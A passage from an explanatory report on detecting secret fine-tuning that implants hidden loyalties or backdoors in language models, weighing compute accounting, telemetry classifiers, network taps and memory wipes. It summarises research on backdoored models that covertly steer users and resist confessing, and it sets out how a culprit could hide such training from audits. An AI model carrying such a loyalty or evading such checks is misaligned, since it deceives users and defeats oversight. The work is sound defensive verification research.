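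Casper and colleagues agree with the Frontier Model Forum that companies should be able to use practical approximations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose AI models allow a provider to estimate training compute from its hardware or from the model's size and data, provided that it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent.

That tolerance is reasonable for deciding whether a model is near a legal threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest K2 model would be well below that even with a 30 per cent error. But for a run of 1.5 million GPU-hours, 30 per cent is 450,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 1,500 times the size of the Saturday job. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a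 third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so a company could comply with the guidelines and still give an auditor no useful evidence about small training stages.

### How large a loss must be to stand out

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same statistical problem for decades. At a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, they add the material that arrived to the opening stock, then subtract what left and the closing stock. The result, called "material unaccounted for", is almost never exactly zero because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. Inspectors therefore need a rule for deciding when it is too large.

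Suppose nothing is missing and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever the difference exceeds 1.645σ, errors alone will trigger one 5 per cent of the time. Now suppose somebody has removed an amount L. The bell curve keeps its shape but moves up by L. For 95 per cent of it to lie above the alarm level, L has to exceed that level by another 1.645σ:

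L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

A loss of only 1.645σ would trigger the alarm half the time.

For a large plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a σ of 1 per cent, a typical standard for this kind of plant, is 80 kilograms. Inspectors could reliably detect a loss from the annual balance only if it were about 264 kilograms or more. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors also use seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

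For the 50,000-chip company, the errors in the table combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, assuming they are independent. In thousands of GPU-hours:

σ = √(50² + 60² + 100² + 200² + 300²) ≈ 382

The alarm level is then about 630,000 GPU-hours, so the unexplained 500,000 in the example would not trigger an alarm. A hidden job would have to use about 1.26 million GPU-hours to have a 95 per cent chance of being detected. The Saturday job would change the remainder by less than a thousandth of a standard deviation.

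The detectable loss rises in proportion to the error. For the same fleet over the same month, it would be:

| Standard deviation, as a share of available compute | Loss found 95% of the time | Equivalent number of chips running all month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 118,000 GPU-hours | 165 |
| 1% | 1.2 million GPU-hours | 1,650 |
| 6% | 7.1 million GPU-hours | 9,900 |

The last row applies if Dean and Larsen's 6 per cent is a standard deviation. If they mean it as an upper limit on the error, at most 2.2 million GPU-hours could go unnoticed. Either way, the balance is much better at finding an undeclared pretraining run than an undeclared fine-tuning job.

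A company can detect smaller losses by improving its least accurate measurement. Cutting the idle-time error from 300,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours would reduce the smallest detectable loss from 1.26 million to about 850,000 GPU-hours. Halving all the other errors instead would reduce it only to about 1.06 million.

Closing the account every day would also help catch a job that runs within one day. If errors are independent from day to day, the daily σ is about 70,000 GPU-hours. Thirty tests a month would produce more false alarms, so the auditor has to set a stricter alarm level, which raises the multiple of σ from 3.3 to about 4.6. The detectable loss is then about 320,000 GPU-hours in a single day. Work spread across the month would be harder to catch this way.

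Some errors, such as a wrong chip count, affect every balance in the same direction. An auditor can estimate such an error from past months and subtract it, but if somebody was already using undeclared compute in those months, the auditor will subtract that too.

Compute is also harder to measure again than plutonium, which inspectors can reweigh if they doubt a figure. An auditor cannot go back and observe what a chip did, and so depends on readings that a device recorded at the time.

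With such readings, the auditor can check the idle entries directly. If 2 per cent of the 3.1 million idle GPU-hours were undeclared work, the monthly balance would almost certainly miss those 62,000 GPU-hours. But if the auditor picked 150 of the idle hours at random and compared each with a trustworthy record of the chip's power use, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in which the chip was working.

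## How much compute it takes to implant a loyalty, against the error in the accounts

Fine-tuning that implants a loyalty can use far less compute than the error in a large company's compute records. In the example below, the fine-tuning takes about 4 GPU-hours, and the records for the fleet it runs on could be wrong by 10 million GPU-hours.

### The footprint of one tuning run

A run's compute footprint is the chip time it uses. The estimate starts from the rule of six FLOP per active weight per token, which *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, derives for a layer with n weights. On the way forward, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2n operations. Training then makes two calculations on the way back. One works out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the earlier layers need, and the other how it depends on the weights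 themselves. Each costs another 2n:

2n + 2n + 2n = 6n

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the same count. It leaves out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another, because attention typically took less than 10 per cent of the compute in the paper's models.

Adapters save less compute than their size suggests. An adapter may have only 0.2 per cent as many weights as the model, but every token still has to pass forward through the frozen weights, and the error has to pass back through them. Training skips only the gradients for the frozen weights, which lowers the compute from six FLOP per weight per token to about four. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training published models, instead adjusts for frozen weights with an empirical factor of 0.2 to 0.5. The estimates below use six FLOP throughout,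 so they somewhat overstate the compute needed to train adapters.

Take a model with 100 billion active weights and a tuning run of 10 million tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 would need about 4.2 hours for this. At $3 per GPU-hour, that costs about $13.

If the company has 500,000 such chips, they supply 168 million GPU-hours in two weeks (500,000 × 336). An error of 6 per cent, which Dean and Larsen hope robust auditing could achieve, is about 10 million GPU-hours, or 2.4 million times the compute of the tuning run. To use that much compute, the run would have to process about 24 trillion tokens, 1.6 times as many as were used to pretrain the largest K2 model.

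No plausible improvement in the accounts would reduce their error below the compute used in the tuning run. If the company overstated each chip's idle time by 0.03 seconds over the two weeks, the total error would be as large as the whole run. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the European Commission's 30 per cent tolerance for a single model's training compute allows an error five million times the size of the run.

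### How much training the experiments used

Ten million tokens is an assumption, so it needs checking against models that researchers have trained to hide something. The closest case is *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, in which Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action that would favour that politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

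Training made about 1.35 passes through a set of 60,237 conversations. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the new test conversations where it should have. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations when the user had no such intentions, and in at most one in 100 when the conversation was about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of drawing the loyalty out by questioning, with 150 responses for each model at each level of prior knowledge:

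| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The circumstances that activate this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the circumstances and the principal | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

An automated auditing agent did better in the last case, bringing out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its 20 audits of each model. But even these results are hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave similar answers in 70 per cent of audits before any loyalty training.

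In a second experiment, Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty examples into ordinary conversations, at 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent of the total. Each time, they trained the 7-billion-weight model on about 48,000 loyalty examples and changed only the amount of ordinary text. The loyalty appeared in 61.5, 64.5 and 55.5 per cent of the relevant tests, with no clear trend. But the diluted models showed it in only 3 of 300 audits by the automated agent. The loyalty was evidently much weaker in conversations unlike the training data, though Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could fix this.

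In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. They trained 56 versions, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, one of which was subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. For each behaviour they used either 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary, or 40,000 documents describing a model that behaved that way. Further training made the models less likely to confess.

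An investigating agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. That rose to 58 per cent with the best extra tool. How a model was trained mattered at least as much as the tools. The average success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

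Lamerton and Roger do not report how much compute they used. The following estimates for both projects assume 2,000 tokens per example and H100s at 40 per cent utilisation:

| Training | Model size | Examples seen | Estimated GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow loyalty | 1.5 billion | 81,000 | 1 |
| Narrow loyalty | 7 billion | 81,000 | 5 |
| Narrow loyalty | 32 billion | 81,000 | 22 |
| Narrow loyalty, diluted to 3.125% | 7 billion | 1.5 million | 91 |
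| AuditBench behaviour, from conversations | 70 billion | 6,000 | 4 |
| AuditBench behaviour, from documents | 70 billion | 40,000 | 24 |

The AuditBench figures leave out the training against confessing. If the examples were five times longer than assumed, every estimate would be about five times as high, and the largest would still be under 500 GPU-hours. The example of 4.2 GPU-hours is therefore at the low end of a realistic range, but the whole range is tiny compared with 10 million GPU-hours.

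### Backdoors from a few hundred examples

A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response takes even less training. Lamerton and Roger trained one into the 7-billion-weight model for comparison, and it worked every time after 896 examples. Under the same assumptions, that training would take about three minutes on one chip. After around 1,000 examples, though, the model also gave the secret response to as many as 21 per cent of inputs without the trigger, which any tester would notice. That rate fell to 1 per cent only after 16,000 examples. A backdoor may therefore need many times more training to stay hidden than to work.

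Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to implant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models read over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

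The researchers counted 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents, more than the 290,000 Banerjee and Aarne estimated. These made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. One H100 would take about 83 seconds to process them, out of a pretraining run of roughly 14,000 GPU-hours.

The backdoor's success in fine-tuning also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a later experiment in which 32 fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens another model's conversations for misuse.

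If this pattern holds for larger models, implanting a loyalty becomes easier to hide as a company grows. When the company doubles its fleet, a 6 per cent error in its accounts covers twice as much compute, while the number of poisoned examples needed stays about the same.

A loyalty is more complex than these simple behaviours, however. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the backdoors as designed to trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviour needs more data, or whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Lamerton and Roger's loyalty took about 67 times as many distinct examples as their fixed backdoor, which suggests that more complex behaviour does need more data.

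### What would make the footprint larger

A broad loyalty, in which the model decides for itself when and how to help its principal, would probably take more training than any of these, but nobody has shown how much. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats as an open question whether current methods can produce one, and Banerjee and Aarne believed that the models available when they wrote lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it.

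A rough guess is that a broad loyalty would need 67 times as many examples as the narrow one, applying the same factor again. That would be about 4 million examples, or 8 billion tokens. Training the model with 100 billion active weights on them would take about 3,400 GPU-hours. Even if the factor were 100 times too low, the training would still take fewer GPU-hours than the 10-million-hour error.

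Reinforcement learning might suit a broad loyalty better than training on examples, because it can reward a model for exercising judgement, but it takes more compute per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts ten FLOP per weight per token: two to generate the attempts, two to score them with a reference copy of the model, and the usual six for the update. Generation also uses chips inefficiently, because it is limited by memory speed. At 5 per cent utilisation for generation and 40 per cent for everything else, a billion tokens of attempts would take about 1,700 GPU-hours.

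A culprit may also want the loyalty to survive later training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Planting the loyalty more firmly, or planting it again after each later stage, would multiply the compute by the number of repeats. Planting it last avoids this weakening. Training a model not to confess, as in AuditBench, adds another stage of broadly similar size.

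Few people would get all this right the first time, but even a thousand trials of the 10-million-token run would take 4,200 GPU-hours, or 0.04 per cent of the error in the account.

Testing could easily take more compute than training, because the culprit needs to know that the loyalty appears when it should and stays hidden otherwise. Running 100,000 test conversations of 2,000 tokens each, at two FLOP per weight per token and 5 per cent utilisation, would take about 225 GPU-hours, more than 50 times as much as the tuning.

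| Activity | GPU-hours | Share of a 10-million-hour error |
|---|---|---|
| One tuning run of 10 million tokens | 4.2 | 0.00004% |
| Reinforcement learning on a billion tokens | 1,700 | 0.02% |
| Tuning on 8 billion tokens | 3,400 | 0.03% |
| A thousand trials of the first run | 4,200 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 test conversations after each of those trials | 225,000 | 2% |

Even doing everything in the table would take less compute than 3 per cent of the error in the accounts. Writing the training examples also takes compute, but it doesn't require the company's weights, so the culprit could do it on somebody else's chips.

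### Data added to a declared run

A culprit could add the examples to a run the company has already declared instead of starting a separate job. As with the 400 conversations added to sft-2, the run uses no extra compute if the 10 million tokens replace other text. If they are added on top of a declared run of 2 billion tokens, they increase its compute by half a per cent.

Experiments suggest that a culprit loses little by mixing the training examples for a loyalty with clean data. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger implanted still appeared in more than half of the relevant tests when its examples made up about 3 per cent of the data.

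No compute record can reveal this method, so the auditor has to look for the added examples in the data itself.

But the culprit still risks someone reading the examples. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each of their diluted datasets were. In the 12.5 per cent mix, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating came from the loyalty data, as did 3 of 5 in the 6.25 per cent mix and 1 of 3 in the 3.125 per cent mix. These are small numbers, but the examples were blatant enough that finding one would justify an investigation. They warn that subtler data might escape such a monitor altogether.

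The data for a separate job doesn't have to pass through the company's review, but the job usually leaves an entry in the scheduler.

### Matching jobs instead of adding them up

The 4.2 GPU-hour run is too small to find in the accounts of total compute, but checking each job against its explanation might reveal it. The run takes about half an hour on a machine with eight chips, and somebody still has to explain its entry in the job records, which lists a start time, an account and a machine.

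The two methods differ in what they compare. A total account combines the errors of half a million chips and asks whether the remainder is too large. Job-by-job matching asks whether each entry has a purpose, an owner and a declared output, so an error in the idle hours of another building makes no difference. The advantage is visible if the auditor closes the account over smaller and smaller units:

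| Unit | GPU-hours available | Share used by the tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, two weeks | 168 million | 0.0000025% |
| 1,000-chip cluster, one day | 24,000 | 0.02% |
| Eight-chip machine, one day | 192 | 2% |
| Eight-chip machine, the hour of the run | 8 | 53% |

The fleet has 62,500 such machines, which adds up to 21 million machine-hours in two weeks. No person could check every hour, but a program could match most of them to jobs and leave the rest for people to check.

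Dean and Larsen would use their proposed workload database mainly to calculate totals, but one entry in their sample is for only 0.4 GPU-hours, about a tenth of what the tuning run used. The database could therefore support a much more sensitive check than the published percentages allow.

An auditor who investigated every unmatched job above 20 GPU-hours and sampled the rest would probably miss this one. It would be better to select jobs by what they read and wrote. A job of any size that read a late checkpoint and saved new weights or an adapter should need a declared purpose, while a job that read no weights could go into the sample. Selecting jobs this way requires storage logs as well as scheduler entries.

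The scheduler may also record more GPU-hours than the training itself uses. A model with 100 billion active weights could have 1.5 trillion in total, which would take up 3 terabytes at two bytes each. One eight-chip machine with 640 gigabytes of memory could not hold them, so the job might need 64 chips. The training would then take about four minutes. If loading the model took another 20 minutes, the scheduler would record about 26 GPU-hours.

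Extra work by the culprit also matters more here than in the totals. Suppose an auditor investigates a random 1 per cent of small unexplained jobs. A single tuning run has a 1 per cent chance of being picked. If the culprit ran 100 trials as separate jobs, the auditor has a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. With 1,000 trials, which add 0.04 per cent to the error in the totals, the chance is over 99.99 per cent. The auditor would still have to recognise what the job was for.

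Matching fails if one entry covers too much compute. An engineer who books an eight-chip machine for a week of experiments has 1,344 GPU-hours under one entry, and half an hour of tuning on all eight chips is 0.3 per cent of that. Matching also fails if the explanation is plausible but false. A culprit could declare the job as a formatting test, and every log would be consistent with that, so the auditor would have to examine the data and the output, as with any declared run. A job that bypassed the scheduler would have no entry to match.

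### What the totals can still find

Compute totals remain useful for detecting large undeclared runs. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic has said that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the stages after pretraining. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. This is 42 per cent of what the 500,000-chip fleet supplies in two weeks, and seven times the 6 per cent error.

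A company could still hide the run by spreading it evenly over more than 14 weeks. The run would then use less than 10 million GPU-hours in each two-week period, and no single report would show a remainder larger than the expected error. An auditor should therefore add up the remainders across reports, because a hidden run would push them all in the same direction, while random errors would partly cancel out.

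Lifland wants the totals to let companies show credibly what share of their compute goes to AI research and development, and an error of a few per cent does not prevent that. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, go further and treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This is sensible when the aim is to slow AI development, since small jobs add little to the total. But their rule would let a company ignore the tuning that implants a loyalty, so an auditor who relies on the same database should insist that even the smallest jobs stay in it.

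## Signs of training that no log mentions

A job that bypasses the scheduler leaves no entry in its log, but the job's chips still draw power and it still has to load the model's weights from somewhere. Sensors and network equipment can record both, so an auditor can check their readings for activity missing from the logs.

### How training differs from inference on a chip

Training takes about three times as many FLOP per token as inference, and roughly three times as much energy, because inference skips the backward pass. For adapter training, the ratio is only about two.

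A power meter measures energy per second, not per token, and a busy chip may draw close to its maximum power during either kind of work. To use this ratio, an auditor would also have to know how many tokens the chip processed.

Memory use is another clue. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight to hold the weights, gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Inference needs two bytes or fewer per weight, plus some working space. But training an adapter needs the extra bytes only for the adapter's own weights, so most of this difference disappears.

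Every training step repeats the same forward pass, backward pass and update, so power and memory readings tend to rise and fall at regular intervals throughout the run. Readings during inference tend to be less regular because user requests vary in length and arrive at uneven intervals.

### A classifier that uses nine readings

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that recognises training from such signs. Once a second, the program takes nine readings that Nvidia chips already report: power, temperature, two clock speeds, two measures of how busy the chip is, the amount of memory in use, and data traffic in each direction. None of these reveals the model's weights, data or code.

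The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The rest were other work, such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining, or recordings of idle chips. The program divides each run into 30-second windows and describes each window with 166 numbers. 400 decision trees then vote on whether the window shows training.

The level of activity alone was a poor guide to whether a chip was training a model. On one type of chip, Rahman and Tajdari measured how much arithmetic 286 non-training setups did for each byte they moved to or from memory, and 101 of them fell within the range for training. The classifier therefore separates training from inference mainly by patterns over time.

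The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It was also over 99 per cent accurate on each of the tested chip models that were not in its training data, which matters because companies keep buying new kinds of chip.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and retraining the classifier on the disguises. The classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on and, in the first four rounds, an average of 95.2 per cent of new ones. In the last round, they let the evader study the previous classifier's inner workings, and detection of new disguises fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. Detection was lowest for adapter tuning, which is also one of the least compute-intensive ways to implant a loyalty.

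The classifier did much better when the disguised training used several chips at once. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of this training, partly because the chips exchange data in a recognisable pattern. This is encouraging because secretly tuning a very large model would require many chips, but none of the experiments used more than eight.

These figures assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. A customer who rents chips usually cannot change what the cloud provider measures, but a company that runs its own machines controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that monitoring such a company would require protected hardware to take and sign the readings and to confirm that nobody had replaced the classifier. The Manifund funding page for a follow-up project, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, cites the risk of falsified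 readings as the reason for moving to separate sensors.

A small experiment suggests that outside sensors could add information as well as security. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared its power readings with the chip's own. During undisguised work, each one-watt rise in the chip's reading came with a rise of about 0.97 watts at the wall. During some disguised jobs, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 during ordinary AI and scientific work. The chip's readings did not include this extra power.

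### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company declares 100,000 windows as inference, or about 833 GPU-hours. Ten of them, equal to five minutes on one chip, are really training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others, which would give:

| What the chip was doing | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
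| Hidden training | About 10 | About 0 | 10 |
| Inference | About 3,060 | About 96,930 | 99,990 |

Only about one flag in 300 would be real. If the classifier caught 43 per cent of the hidden windows, as with the hardest disguise, only about one flag in 700 would be real. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01 per cent, about 1/300 of the measured rate. An auditor can make the classifier stricter without retraining it, but it would then miss more real training.

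If the ten hidden windows are consecutive, the auditor can group all the windows into 10,000 five-minute blocks and treat each block as one case. Almost no honest block would have most of its windows flagged if false alarms were independent, but an inference job that looks like training in one window will probably look like it in the next. In the worst case, about 3 per cent of honest blocks would be flagged throughout, leaving 306 false alarms and one real one. The share of alarms that are real would be no higher than before, but investigators would have a tenth as many to examine.

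The false-alarm rate at a real company could also be quite different from 3.06 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments did not include a service that answers many users at once, and most of a large company's inference chips run such services. An auditor would need to measure the rate on the company's own machines, at times when other evidence shows that the machines were not training.

### Clusters where training is normal

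On a research cluster, even an accurate classifier can't distinguish a hidden training job from the declared ones. In the invented accounts of the 50,000-chip company, declared training and experiments used 21.5 million of the 36 million GPU-hours available in a month. If somebody hid a tuning job among them, the classifier would correctly label it as training, but the label wouldn't show the auditor that the job was undeclared.

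Classification is useful only where training isn't supposed to happen, such as on clusters that serve customers or in jobs the company has declared as evaluations or data processing. It does not help detect examples that somebody added to a declared training run, because the chips were supposed to be training anyway.

Telemetry is still useful on a research cluster for checking the hours that the company recorded as idle. An auditor doesn't need a workload classifier for this, because a chip that draws several hundred watts with no recorded job needs an explanation, whatever it was computing.

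The readings take little space to store. Nine readings a second from 50,000 chips come to about 1.2 trillion a month. At two bytes each, they would fill 2.3 terabytes, about as much as three copies of the largest K2 model. A company that deletes them after a few days loses useful evidence to save very little space.

### Loading the weights

A tuning job has to load the whole model, whether it trains on a few hundred examples or several million. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, that is 2 terabytes. Ten million tokens of training text take up about 40 megabytes, so the weights are about 50,000 times larger than the data. A culprit who finds a way to implant a loyalty with half as many examples will use less chip time but will still have to load all the weights.

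Loads are also easier to count than GPU-hours. If a company serves its model from 3,125 groups of chips and restarts each group once a week, it loads the weights about 446 times a day. If the storage system delivered the weights 447 times in one day and the serving software recorded 446 restarts, one load is unexplained. Failed and repeated loads will cause some mismatches even when nothing is hidden, but an auditor can investigate them one at a time.

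Storage records can also narrow the classifier's alarms. A machine serving customers reads weights but has little reason to write new ones. Suppose that a write of new weights follows every real alarm but only one in 200 of the 3,060 false ones. An auditor who looks only at alarms followed by such a write would have about 15 false alarms and 10 real ones, few enough to investigate.

However, central storage does not record every load. Machines often keep recently used checkpoints on local drives, and some clusters load a model once and then copy it from machine to machine. In either case, a tuning job can start without reading anything from central storage. If the weights are already in a chip's memory, the job may not need to load them at all.

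### Watching transfers

Weights that leave a data centre are easy or hard to notice depending on their size. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, estimates the normal traffic of a 256-chip unit serving a language model. The unit produces about 385,000 tokens a second. Each one travels in a package of roughly 250 bytes, most of which is formatting, so the unit sends out about 96 megabytes a second. Various transfers compare with that as follows:

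| What moves | Size | Equivalent in the unit's normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint, a trillion weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 5.8 hours |
| The same checkpoint compressed to 4 bits per weight | 500 gigabytes | 1.4 hours |
| Adapter with 0.1% as many weights | 2 gigabytes | 21 seconds |
| Training text of 10 million tokens | About 40 megabytes | 0.4 seconds |

An alarm based on volume could catch the full checkpoint, even if somebody sent it slowly over several days. It would probably not catch the adapter, which is no larger than many ordinary files.

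In the earlier case of an engineer who tuned a private model on rented servers, the company's best chance to notice was therefore when the checkpoint left its systems. A company should set volume alarms on outgoing transfers but not expect them to work for incoming ones.

The company has another chance to catch an adapter once it is inside, because merging it into the model means reading 2 terabytes and writing another 2. But serving software can also load the adapter separately, which requires reading only a small file, so the software should refuse any adapter whose hash is not on an approved list.

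### Evidence that the company does not control

An administrator can switch off storage logs, and the owner of a machine can falsify its telemetry. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined how a verifier could get evidence from an operator who wants to cheat. Their subject is agreements between states, and they drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work without the others:

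| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and chip suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power and similar signals, to compare with what declared work should need | Needs new sensors and probably a separate trusted cluster |
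| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Investigators look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information by human and electronic means | Other parties cannot easily check it |

The on-chip layer could include saved copies of weights, as in Shavit's scheme. Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect a determined cheat could get around the three technical layers until substantially more research and development is done.

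Training that instills a secret loyalty is harder for an auditor to find than the work Baker and colleagues consider, which occupies thousands of chips for several months. One engineer could carry out a tuning run of 4 GPU-hours without telling anybody. Of the technical layers, network taps look the most promising for such a small job, because they can record that a model was loaded even if the training took only minutes.

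### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On an optical fibre, a passive splitter can divert part of the light to a second device. In Cankaya's design, this device records the time, the addressing information and a hash of the contents. The company keeps the contents and must produce them if the auditor questions an entry.

What a tap can show depends on where it sits:

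| Position | What passes through | Cankaya's cost estimate, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Prompts, answers, commands and files | About 0.01% or less |
| Storage network | Weights being loaded, datasets being read, checkpoints being saved | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |

The storage network matters most for fine-tuning. A tap on it would record the 2-terabyte load even if an administrator had turned off the storage service's own log. Cankaya thinks hashing all of this traffic is plausible, whereas the links between chips carry so much data that a tap could record only random samples.

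Passive splitters work only on light, so they can't tap the copper cables that increasingly connect chips in the same rack. The 72 chips in Nvidia's NVL72 rack have enough combined memory to tune an adapter for a trillion-weight model, so the training traffic might never cross a tapped cable. The auditor could still see the model being loaded and the result being saved, unless both stayed inside the rack.

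Taps at the edge of the data centre are cheaper, and several research groups have designed systems that use them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor can demand the original data afterwards. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* adds a limit on how much information could be hidden in the output. The verifier picks an output at random, and the company must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A more accurate prediction means that the output can contain less hidden information.

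If this left room for only a tenth of a bit of hidden information per token, sending out a 2-gigabyte adapter at 385,000 tokens a second would take nearly five days, and a full checkpoint would take 13 years. This would protect strongly against theft of the model. But it would not stop somebody from tuning the model and deploying it within the same data centre, because the tuned model would never have to leave.

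### Memory wipes

A memory wipe would deal with weights that are already on a machine. If a cluster starts a period with empty memory, any later job has to load its model over the network, where a tap can record it. But it is hard to prove that the memory is empty when the company controls the machine.

*Memory Wipes*, a report by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a method that fills a machine's memory instead of trusting the company to clear it. The verifier sends a short random seed, from which the machine computes enough values to fill all its memory. The verifier then asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. That is enough time to look up a value but not to recompute it, so a machine that answers correctly in time must have been storing the values, with no room for anything else. Every connected machine has to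 do this at the same time, or somebody could move data from one to another.

The firm tried a basic version of the procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory. It then estimated from speed tests on a server with H200 chips that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Including 15 terabytes of disks could raise that to over 24 hours, because the test drive slowed to about 160 megabytes a second once its fast cache was full. Nobody has yet run the procedure on a full GB200 tray.

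A 43-minute wipe would take 3 per cent of a cluster's time if done daily and about 0.4 per cent if done weekly. A company might accept a weekly wipe on a serving cluster, particularly if the machines had no disks. Wiping research clusters would be much more disruptive because they depend more on local storage.

Amodo Design hopes to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped, for the operating system and drivers. That is far smaller than a full model, but a small adapter for the largest K2 model would fit. A wipe could therefore force a culprit to reload the base model but leave an adapter in place.

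### How ready the technology is

By summer 2026, this work had reached small pilots. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot under construction that combines network taps with re-running sampled inference on a rack of H200 chips. The firm was also working on power analysis and memory wipes. Cankaya had written in April that a working prototype would be the most convincing evidence for taps. Researchers were also still debating the basic aims. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a June working paper on equipment that could be added quickly to existing data centres, includes a request for other researchers to say where they disagree about objectives and threats.

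Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project to test a complete system on 16 H100 chips in a working research cluster. The host institute runs the attacks, Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, and the results will be published even if the system fails. One target is to estimate computation from power readings to within 10 per cent. Sixteen chips supply 384 GPU-hours a day, so a 10 per cent error would be about 38 GPU-hours a day, nine times the 4.2 GPU-hour tuning run.

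Lucid Computing also cites a status report by Amodo Design that rated the secure installation of taps and the physical security around them as "not on track". An audit needs both, because a tap on the wrong cable can miss the relevant traffic. A tap also cannot recover traffic from before it was installed, so if a company has already trained a model, an auditor has to rely on whatever storage logs, telemetry and network records the company or its suppliers kept at the time.

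## Which records outside auditors can see and who decides

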